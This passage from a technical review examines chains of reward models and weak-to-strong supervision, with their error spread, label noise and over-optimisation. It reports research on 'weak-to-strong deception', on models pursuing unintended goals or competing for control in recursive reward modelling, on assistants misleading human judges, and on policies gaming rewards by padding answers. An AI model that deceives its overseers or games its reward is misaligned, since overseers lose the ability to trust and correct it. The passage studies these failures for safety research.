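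loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ · distance from the pretrained model

The distance is the average squared difference between the student's internal activations and those of a frozen copy of the model from before training. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The smallest of the three values tested, 0.0001, worked best.

The table shows how many percentage points the student gained over its teacher on three helpfulness datasets. Each model trained on one dataset, and the last two columns give its average result on the other two.

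| Student and training dataset | Same dataset, ordinary | Same dataset, ANCHOR | Other datasets, ordinary | Other datasets, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
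| Qwen, UltraFeedback | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

A larger student did not always outperform its teacher. With ordinary training, Qwen did worse than its teacher on two of the three datasets it had trained on. ANCHOR fixed both cases but did not help everywhere. After training on HelpSteer3, the Qwen student with ANCHOR was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Its positive average in the table comes entirely from UltraFeedback.

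The students often gained more over their teachers on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, because the teachers' accuracy fell even further there. The students' own accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was still poor. Across all the experiments, ordinary students were 1.0 point below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points below it on the others. Only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points came from weak labels. The other 5.2 would have been lost even if the student had trained on the original labels. Replacing machine labels with human ones from the same source would therefore close only a small part of the gap.

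The problem is harder when the teacher has to label unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used its labels for distorted photographs to train a stronger model. The stronger model was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

They then tried a similar change with preferences. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned from comparisons about helpfulness, then labelled pairs about harmlessness. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on those labels with a form of DPO, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged the answers.

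| Source of the labels | Win rate | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (baseline) | 59.8% | 0% |
| One weak teacher | 61.4% | 22% |
| Three weak teachers, equal weights | 62.7% | 41% |
| Three weak teachers, learned weights | 64.0% | 59% |
| True labels (ceiling) | 67.0% | 100% |

RAVEN, the method with learned weights, starts with examples on which all the teachers agree. It then trains the student on a weighted average of the teachers' labels and adjusts the weights during training. In the image experiments, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no true labels. The three teachers differed only in the random numbers used in training, so they probably shared many mistakes. Even so, using all three recovered more than twice as much of the gap as using one.

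Jeon and colleagues also tested bootstrapping. On three image datasets with unfamiliar data, it raised the average share of the gap recovered from 1.8% to 6.7%. In text classification, it did slightly worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training in six of seven comparisons. They did not test it on preference data, so the case for intermediate models in reward modelling is no stronger than it was in 2023.

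### Mistakes where the teacher is unsure

A chain of small steps might still be safer than one large step, even if it is no more accurate. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student's mistakes tend to occur where its teacher couldn't recognise them, a pattern they call weak-to-strong deception.

The researchers used the teacher's labels to train one version of the student only to prefer harmless responses. They trained another version with an additional goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one setting, this goal directly rewarded the student when it already preferred the harmful response. In another, it came from 4,000 examples about helpfulness. The researchers then looked at the test pairs that the first version judged correctly and the second got wrong.

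They counted a model as knowing the answer to a pair if, after training on true labels, it gave the correct response a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is

deception score = new mistakes on pairs that only the strong model knows / all new mistakes

Suppose the conflicting goal causes 200 new mistakes. If 80 of them are on pairs that the strong model can judge correctly and the weak model can't, the score is 0.4. In the reward-modelling experiments, which used GPT-2 and OPT models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the difference in capability grew.

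The word "deception" suggests an intention that this measure can't establish. Part of the rise occurs because a stronger model can answer more questions correctly, which creates more opportunities for mistakes of this kind. Yang and colleagues checked this in a related experiment and found that the score grew faster than the share of test pairs where such mistakes were possible. A simpler explanation than deception is that a teacher with low confidence gives labels close to 50%, so the student learns those preferences less firmly and a conflicting goal can overturn them more easily. The practical danger is the same either way, because the mistakes are concentrated where the teacher is least able to find them.

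Training the student only on labels that were both correct and confident did not reduce the deception score, so a confidence threshold may do little to prevent deception. When Yang and colleagues used bootstrapping, placing another model between the weak teacher and Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell and accuracy rose. They suggest that the intermediate model has some knowledge that the weak teacher lacks. They describe the benefit as limited, and they tested bootstrapping only by training policies directly on preferences, with helpfulness as the conflicting goal.

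### Helping a person to judge

Recursive reward modelling begins with tasks that people can judge unaided. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a person first trains agent 1 by giving feedback that trains a reward model. Agent 1 then helps the person evaluate agent 2's work, and agent 2 helps the person evaluate agent 3's. At step k, agent k−1 might summarise information, check details or solve a smaller problem, but the person still gives the feedback that trains agent k's reward model.

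The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge its work directly, a person would have to read every novel. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant has its own reward model, which learns from human feedback on its assistant's narrower task. The person uses the assistants' reports to decide which of two novels is better, and that decision becomes a label for the novel-writing agent's reward model.

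An invented example illustrates how much time this could save. Suppose the novelist's reward model needs 1,000 comparisons, and reading two novels takes 16 hours. Without assistants, the comparisons would take 16,000 hours. With four assistants, each comparison might take half an hour, so all 1,000 would take 500 hours. If each assistant needs 2,000 human judgements of three minutes each, training them takes another 400 hours. The total falls from 16,000 hours to 900, but the number of human judgements rises from 1,000 to 9,000. The label multiplier would not reflect this saving, because each label takes less time but more labels are needed.

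The estimate depends on the assistants' work being quick to check. To judge a summary of a whole novel, a person would still have to read the novel. The assistant might have to learn from work on single chapters, which people can check quickly, and then apply what it learned to whole books. That would bring back the problem of distribution shift.

The proposal depends on two stated assumptions:

- A reward model can learn what the user wants accurately enough.
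- For many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

Some mathematical problems fit the second assumption. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed route is quick. The assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. The paper's solution is to ask for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

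Each assistant's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. Otherwise the person would need an equally capable agent to train the assistant, and the process could never start.

Another risk of dividing up the evaluation is that some aspect of the story goes unchecked. If no assistant checks for consistency, a character could die in chapter 4 and return without explanation in chapter 20. The novelist would have no reason to avoid such mistakes, and might make more of them if they helped it score well on something else. The paper suggests training one agent to propose how to divide the evaluation and another to look for missing aspects. It leaves open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as the process continues.

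### What the process converges to

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treated recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification, in which a person works with the help of a model. He used this framing to consider whether the result would do what people want if every step worked perfectly and the process went on indefinitely.

In a three-step chain, model 1 is trained to satisfy a person with no help, model 2 to satisfy a person helped by model 1, and model 3 to satisfy a person helped by model 2. Repeating this without end gives an infinite tree of people and models. Hubinger assumes perfect reward modelling at every step, so each model in the tree is the one that best satisfies the reward learned from the assisted person below it.

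Hubinger compares this tree with the result of imitative amplification, another proposal, in which each new model learns to copy the answers of a person who has help from the previous model. In the ideal limit, the result is equivalent to a very large group of people consulting one another. Such a group's behavior is hard to predict, but all of its decisions come from people.

In recursive reward modelling, some decisions come from models that have searched for whatever earns the most reward. Such a model might find answers that people rate highly for reasons they would reject if they understood them, and then give similar answers when it helps people judge the next model. Hubinger finds it hard to picture clearly what the tree of models would do and calls its alignment "a very open question".

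Training may also produce a model that pursues an unintended goal, even if the reward is correct. Hubinger's version of the proposal therefore has a person, helped by a model, look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, which training then penalises. For other forms of amplification, he suggests checking that a model considers only its current step, not later consequences. That check may not work here, because reward modelling can encourage long-term planning. If the models in the tree have different goals for the final output, they might also compete for control of it.

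The same freedom makes the method attractive, because the models can find ideas no person would have produced and people only have to judge results rather than show how to achieve them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already offered an argument for optimism, similar to a proof by induction. If reward modelling produces an aligned agent whenever the person has trustworthy help, and if errors stay within limits, then every agent in the series is aligned. The reasoning is sound, but Hubinger's concerns apply to the first condition, since even a single round may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The paper does not claim to have established either condition, and it presents the proposal as a research direction that may not succeed.

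### What people still do at each link

The two approaches use human effort in different ways, so they are also likely to fail in different ways.

| | Passing labels upward | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Human work at the start | Labelling data for the smallest model | Judging simple tasks without help |
| Human work at later links | None, apart from any checks | Judging each new agent's work with help, and deciding how to divide the evaluation |
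| Source of improvement | Larger models make better use of their pretraining | Assistants let people make better-informed judgements |
| Likely causes of failure | The student copies its teacher's mistakes, or pretraining has not taught it what people want | Nobody checks an important aspect, an assistant misleads the person, or the work is as hard to judge as to produce |

Recursive reward modelling keeps a person involved at every link, so someone has a chance to notice errors. That chance shrinks as the chain continues, because people do a smaller share of the evaluation and rely more on their AI assistants.

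Developers could also combine the approaches. People with assistants could label a sample of work they couldn't judge alone, and those labels could train the first teacher in a chain or test the models further along it.

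## How errors pass along a chain

Systematic mistakes build up along a chain because, unlike random ones, they don't average out. Whether mistakes follow a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are.

### Random flips

The simplest model of a chain treats each link as a faulty copier that reverses a label with probability e, independently of everything else. After two links, a label is correct if neither link reversed it or if both did. With e = 0.1, that happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. After k links,

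accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2e)^k) / 2

With e = 0.1, accuracy is 90% after one link, 82% after two, 75.6% after three and 66.4% after five. As more links are added, it approaches 50%, the same as guessing.

This is too pessimistic about random mistakes, because a student doesn't copy labels one at a time. It fits a rule to many of them at once. Take a group of similar pairs in which people prefer response A with probability p. After random flips, the share of labels that favour A is

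q = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p)

which means that q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 1/2). If p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, A's share drops from 80% to 74%. A keeps its majority whenever e is below 0.5, so a student with enough labels still learns to prefer A.

Random flips therefore increase the number of labels the student needs without lowering the accuracy it can reach. They multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e but leave the random scatter in the labels about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the student needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

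| Chance of a flip at each link | Accuracy of copied labels after one link | After two links | After five links | Data needed to average out one link's flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 79.5% | 1.2 times as much |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 66.4% | 1.6 times as much |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 53.9% | 2.8 times as much |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 50.5% | 6.3 times as much |

In a chain, most of this extra data is pseudo-labels, which are easy to produce. Random mistakes in the seed labels are harder to offset, because people have to supply the extra labels. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a reward model's mistakes often aren't.

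### A first model that prefers longer answers

Suppose reward model 1 is again 90% accurate, but most of its mistakes have a single cause. Whenever one answer is more than twice as long as the other, it picks the longer one. Such pairs make up 20% of the data, and people prefer the shorter answer in 40% of them, so the model mislabels 8% of all pairs for this reason. It mislabels another 2% at random.

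A student with plenty of pseudo-labels averages out the 2% of labels that are wrong at random and reaches 92% accuracy. Later models in the chain can stay at 92% instead of falling to 66%. But more pseudo-labels won't correct the other 8%, because reward model 1 mislabels every pair in which a much shorter answer is better. The final model makes the same mistake every time, so a policy trained on it can raise its score by padding its answers.

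The student can also favour longer answers in more pairs than reward model 1 does. Reward model 1's predictions may be less confident when the two answers are closer in length, so a confidence threshold discards many of those pairs. This leaves the student's training data with few pairs in which the shorter answer wins, and the student may learn the simpler rule that longer is always better. If that rule decides another 15% of pairs, and people prefer the shorter answer in 40% of those, accuracy drops from 92% to 86%.

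Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give a formula that covers both random and one-sided mistakes. Let a be the chance that a label favouring A gets reversed, and b the chance for a label favouring B. Then

q = (1 − a) · p + b · (1 − p)

With unlimited data, the student's scores for answers A and B differ by log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of the teacher's labels that favour A. If correct labels favour A 80% of the time, the correct difference is 1.39. If the teacher reverses 20% of the labels in each direction, the difference shrinks to 0.75, but the student still prefers A. Now suppose A is the shorter answer, and the teacher reverses half of the labels that favour it and none of the others. Then q is 0.4 and the difference is −0.41, so the student prefers B, and more data makes that result more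 certain.

Developers can sometimes remove a systematic mistake if they know its form. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that the order of two answers affected which one a language model preferred, especially if the model was small. They asked the model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

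### Mistakes that pass the filter

A confidence threshold removes low-confidence labels, so the mistakes that remain are labels the model gave with high confidence. Suppose reward model 1 is well calibrated and labels 10,000 pairs. 6,000 of the labels pass the threshold, with an average confidence of 0.92, so about 480 are wrong. If reward model 2 is trained as though all 6,000 were certain, it may give nearly every one of them a probability above 0.97.

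The 480 mistakes are then much harder to find. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have removed many of them in the first round, but in the second it keeps them along with the correct labels. Comparing the model's confidence with the chain's own labels won't reveal the problem either, because the model's predictions match almost all of those labels.

Other filters have the same weakness, because each removes only the kinds of mistake it can detect. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to add numbers of up to seven digits, and it could also add eight-digit numbers. They then trained it on its own answers to sums with longer numbers, after discarding any answer much shorter than the longest one for numbers of the same length. The model learned nine-digit sums in the first round and made no further progress in 16 rounds. Most of its answers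 to ten-digit sums were wrong, but many of these had the right length and passed the filter.

### How a split decision becomes unanimous

Even a pseudo-label that matches the majority preference can lose information. Suppose that 80% of people prefer a direct answer to one that starts with a follow-up question. If developers ask one person about each of 1,000 such pairs, about 800 labels will favour the direct answer and about 200 will favour the question. A reward model trained on them can learn that the direct answer wins about 80% of the time.

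When this model labels another 1,000 similar pairs, it may mark the direct answer as better in every one. The next model then trains on unanimous labels, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The pseudo-labels leave out the minority view that made the human labels look less consistent.

Developers can avoid this by keeping the probability as the label. Lee and colleagues did so in their work on language models as judges, where a label might give one answer 0.6 and the other 0.4, and they note that this conveys more information than naming a winner. The probabilities still have to match how people are divided. An overconfident model will understate the minority's share even if nobody rounds its labels.

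Self-training makes it harder to choose between exact and rounded probabilities. A model learns nothing from its own exact probabilities, but rounding them erases the disagreement they represent. A separate student can learn from its teacher's exact probabilities, because its own can differ from them before training.

### Mistakes in the seed labels

A chain can also start with bad labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with the choices of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. None of the eight models matched the human label on 7.1% of the pairs, and only one to three did on another 18.7%. Together these pairs make up 25.8% of the dataset, and the share was much higher for comparisons about harmlessness (39%) than for those about helpfulness (21%).

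It doesn't follow that a quarter of the human labels are wrong, because the reward models have their own biases, and several may have learned them from similar data. One member of the committee, PairRM, initially chose the wrong answer to about 60% of RewardBench's safety questions.

To find out who was wrong, Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and had three people judge each pair again. Unlike the original labellers, these people could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers then looked for the causes of three kinds of problem.

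| Cause | No reward model agreed, and the new majority rejected the original label | The new majority found both responses bad | The new annotators disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original labeller | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People used different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
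| Both responses were harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses were wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

When all eight reward models and the new annotators rejected a label, the original labeller had usually made a mistake. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original label favours advice to ask the dog over a suggestion of a dog bed and toys. When the annotators disagreed among themselves, clear mistakes were rare, and most of the disagreement came from taste or standards.

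These percentages come from small samples. Taken at face value, they imply that clear mistakes in the group with no agreement make up at most about 4.6% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%). The remaining groups may contain more, but 4.6% is far below a quarter.

Yeh and colleagues used their findings to clean the data, reversing the labels that no reward model supported and removing the harmlessness pairs with low agreement. A policy trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4o on 100 prompts. It also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the other policy, but each was scored on its own test set. If the researchers also removed doubtful pairs from the test set for the cleaned data, that set would have been easier.

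This kind of cleaning is itself a link in a chain, since it replaces some human judgements with those of the reward models. It would be safer to use the committee to choose which labels people should recheck, an option Yeh and colleagues also suggest.

Another estimate of label noise shows how much the result depends on the method. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, whose labels also come from people, and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. A low figure indicates that the labels are consistent, though they can still be wrong.

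### Shared tastes and hidden traits

Some errors stay hidden because the model that evaluates a student is related to the one that taught it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts and trained separate students on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the students.

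The leakage score measures how far judges favour their own students. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

| Teachers, who also served as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
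| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. The low scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA don't prove that they judge fairly, because a preference they share would cancel out. In further tests, leakage was strongest in the smallest students, perhaps because they mostly learned surface features such as formatting. It also rose with the share of machine-written training data.

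Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same model, belong to the same family, or one descends from the other, for example by training on its outputs. Neighbouring models in a chain are related in at least one of these ways. If the first reward model or a close relative is used to grade the last one, it may give the last model a higher score for having similar preferences. Qiu and colleagues' tree-based experiments carry a similar risk, since GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and evaluated the policies.

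A student may even pick up traits that its training data does not visibly contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who prompted a language model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on these numbers, sometimes showed the same trait. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

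If preference labels can pass on traits in the same way, inspecting pseudo-labels won't reveal everything a student learns from them. It is far from certain that they can, because a label records only a choice between two responses, which carries much less information than a written sequence. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its models, so this explanation is hard to check for those models.

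### What one link can cost

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* includes a comparison that comes close to measuring how much a single link degrades the result. In the usual version of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those judgments, and a policy trains on the reward model's scores. Lee and colleagues also tried a direct version without the reward model, in which the language model rates each of the policy's outputs from 1 to 10 during training.

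Human evaluators preferred the direct version's summaries to the usual version's 60% of the time. Both versions got feedback from the same small language model, PaLM 2 XS. The direct version won 74% of comparisons against the policy from before reinforcement learning, and the usual version won 68%.

Losing information in the copying step is only one possible reason for the difference. The reward model learned from outputs of the initial policy and became less reliable as training changed the policy, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. The language model in the direct version also judged changing outputs, but it did not rely on a reward model trained on the early ones. It gave ratings instead of comparing pairs, which may also have produced a more useful reward. The 60% therefore measures the combined effect of these differences on one task.

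When the much larger PaLM 2 L provided the feedback, a policy trained with the usual version still won 71% of comparisons with the initial policy, close to the 73% for a policy trained on human preferences. A reward model also saves computing power when the judge is large, because the judge doesn't have to rate every output during training. But if the original judge needs little enough computing power to be used directly, adding a reward model may only make the reward worse.

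### Labels built from several verdicts

A pseudo-label can also combine several predictions. A reward model might judge the facts, the reasoning and the tone of an answer separately, then combine the results. Shin and colleagues give limits on the error of such a label. If the rule for combining the parts is correct, and one wrong part always spoils the result, then

largest error rate of any part ≤ error rate of the label ≤ sum of the parts' error rates

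Suppose a chain has ten parts, each 90% accurate, and a label is right only if every part is right. If all ten parts fail on the same examples, 90% of the labels are right. If their mistakes are independent, the figure falls to 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each part fails on a different tenth of the examples, every label is wrong. Overlapping mistakes, which make averaging fail, therefore do the least damage in a chain.

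Errors can matter less for preferences, because one wrong verdict may not change the overall winner. For instance, misjudging a spelling mistake rarely changes which of two novels is judged better. The upper limit still holds, but the label can be more accurate than its least accurate part.

The rule for combining the parts can introduce mistakes even when every part is correct. Shin and colleagues had a model add long numbers by splitting them into blocks. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, but joining these results gives 33105 instead of 3405. Removing sums with this problem raised average accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits from 33.5% to 93.7%.

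Composed labels can be useful even when many are wrong. On questions that require several steps, such as "In what year did the person who issued this proclamation die?", the first round of composed labels was 45% accurate for a 2-billion-parameter model and 65% accurate for a 9-billion-parameter one. Training on these labels improved both models, while training on the models' direct answers helped little. Composed labels are more accurate than direct ones whenever the chance that any part is wrong, plus the rule's error rate, is lower than the model's error rate on the whole problem.

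Another result from the same paper applies to students in general. If the set of rules a student can learn includes the correct one, then with high probability

student error ≤ 2 × label error + terms for limited data and imperfect training

The factor of 2 arises because a student can copy the wrong labels and also disagree with correct ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of them, so the best-fitting student disagrees with at most 10%. If those are all correct labels, the student also repeats every wrong one, and its error could reach 20%. With no better guarantee at later links, the limit would rise to 40% and then 80%. The bound of Wei and colleagues can shrink from link to link because it assumes much more about the data.

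A student's error rate can differ from its teacher's by at most the share of pairs on which the two disagree, which also limits how much the student can improve. If a teacher is wrong on 10% of new pairs and its student disagrees with it on 3%, the student is wrong on at least 7%. Developers can measure this disagreement without human labels and, if it is small, rule out a large improvement.

### Keeping the original data

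Generative models can gradually get worse when each one trains on the outputs of the last, a process known as model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, reports that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. A simple case helps to explain why. Suppose each generation estimates an average and then produces a new batch of data around its estimate, and only the first batch is real. If each batch replaces the one before, every generation adds the same amount of variance to the estimate, so the variance after ten generations is ten times the variance after one.

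If all the batches stay in the data, the second makes up only half of it when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and so on. After ten generations, the variance is about 1.55 times as large as after the first (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100). It never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's variance.

Keeping old data gives less protection against systematic error. Suppose that each model shifts its batch by one unit in the same direction. With replacement, the total shift after ten generations is 9 units. With accumulation, it is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.9 units. This sum grows very slowly, but it has no upper limit.

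The nearest equivalent for reward models is to keep the seed labels in the training data. The self-training methods described earlier do this, but they replace their pseudo-labels each round instead of accumulating them. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for generative models and cites a finding by Bertrand and colleagues (2024) that it avoids collapse if the share of synthetic data is small. In the last round of the Llama experiment, pseudo-labels made up 88% of the training examples.

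Reward models have the advantage that they label responses instead of generating them, so unusual responses can't disappear from a fixed pool between generations, although a filter may stop the model from learning about them. But reward models usually label pairs by picking the more probable winner, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues drew random samples from each model. They left data generated without random sampling, and data filtered by people, to future work. Their result is a good reason to keep the seed labels, but it doesn't guarantee that a chain of reward models will stay accurate.

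*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that even if a model trained on accumulated synthetic data avoids collapse, it can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone.

### What noise-robust training can repair

Some training methods are designed to find and ignore wrong labels. Pan and colleagues developed one, SelectiveRM, which looks for labels that conflict with those of similar examples. It represents each prompt and response as a point, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then matches the labelled examples with the model's predictions. A match is worse if the texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. The method leaves the worst-matching share of examples unmatched, and the model doesn't learn from their labels. The best share to leave out was roughly the share of wrong labels.

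The researchers reversed some of the training labels in three datasets and kept the test labels unchanged. The table gives the average squared error of the resulting reward models.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.057 |

The policy also benefited, though less. On HarmBench, a safety test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

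Qu and colleagues instead trained a small network to give each preference pair a weight. They adjusted the weights so that the policy would make the same choice after a prompt was translated into Chinese and back. When they reversed 20% of the labels in a set of summary comparisons, correct labels received an average weight of 0.72 and reversed ones 0.33. With 40% reversed, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On HH-RLHF, reversing 40% left almost no difference (0.52 and 0.50), so even random mistakes become hard to detect when there are enough of them.

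A chain's systematic mistakes are even harder to detect. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the noise resembles a genuine pattern in the data. In the example of the reward model that prefers longer answers, the wrong labels match those of similar pairs, so they don't look suspicious. If a person had correctly labelled one of those pairs, that label would differ from the others, and the method might discard it.

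## Training a policy on the last reward model

Mistakes in a chain do the most damage when a policy trains on the chain's last reward model. Test accuracy measures how often a reward model is right about ordinary outputs. But training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives an enormous score to one ordinary answer in every 1,000. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, and it is the worse of the two in half of them, so the model's accuracy is 99.9%. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each prompt from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. As n grows, the reward model's accuracy stays at 99.9%, but the chance of returning an overrated answer rises from 1.6% with 16 answers to 63% with 1,000 and over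 99% with 5,000.

Real reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also lead to different choices. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of the same size to judge summaries. Their average accuracy was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

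### One link under controlled conditions

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of outputs. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

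This setup is a chain with one link, in which the gold reward model labels the data for another reward model. It measures only the errors that this link introduces, because the gold model's mistakes about human preferences count as correct.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, one about a tornado had the highest proxy score, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls as the number of answers increases.

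Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each of two methods of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Then

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means an earlier decline. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

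For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 22,000 answers, the score falls to 1.20.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is 1.79. If training continues, the gold score falls to 1.35 at a KL divergence of 64 and to zero at about 148. The proxy score keeps rising, so developers who see only that score can't tell that the gold score is falling.

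Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to systematic errors on outputs unlike the proxy's training data, because random errors alone can't explain it. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. To see the effect of random errors alone, suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed and have variances of 1 and 0.25. An answer 3 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 3/1.25 = 2.4 points above average. The gain in gold score is smaller than the gain in proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score.

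Larger proxies delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, b fell as the proxy grew, while a hardly changed. In the example above, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak to about 41 and raises the peak gold score to 2.24. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. With 2,000 comparisons, the test loss was 0.686 after one pass through the data and 0.684 after four. With 8,000 different comparisons, it was 0.655 after one pass.

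The usual penalty on KL divergence was no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Training directly on preference pairs without a reward model does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A correction for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

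### How far a policy can safely move

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy chooses among the answers after seeing M comparisons, and its KL divergence can't exceed a budget K. Its average gain over the starting policy then satisfies

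gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

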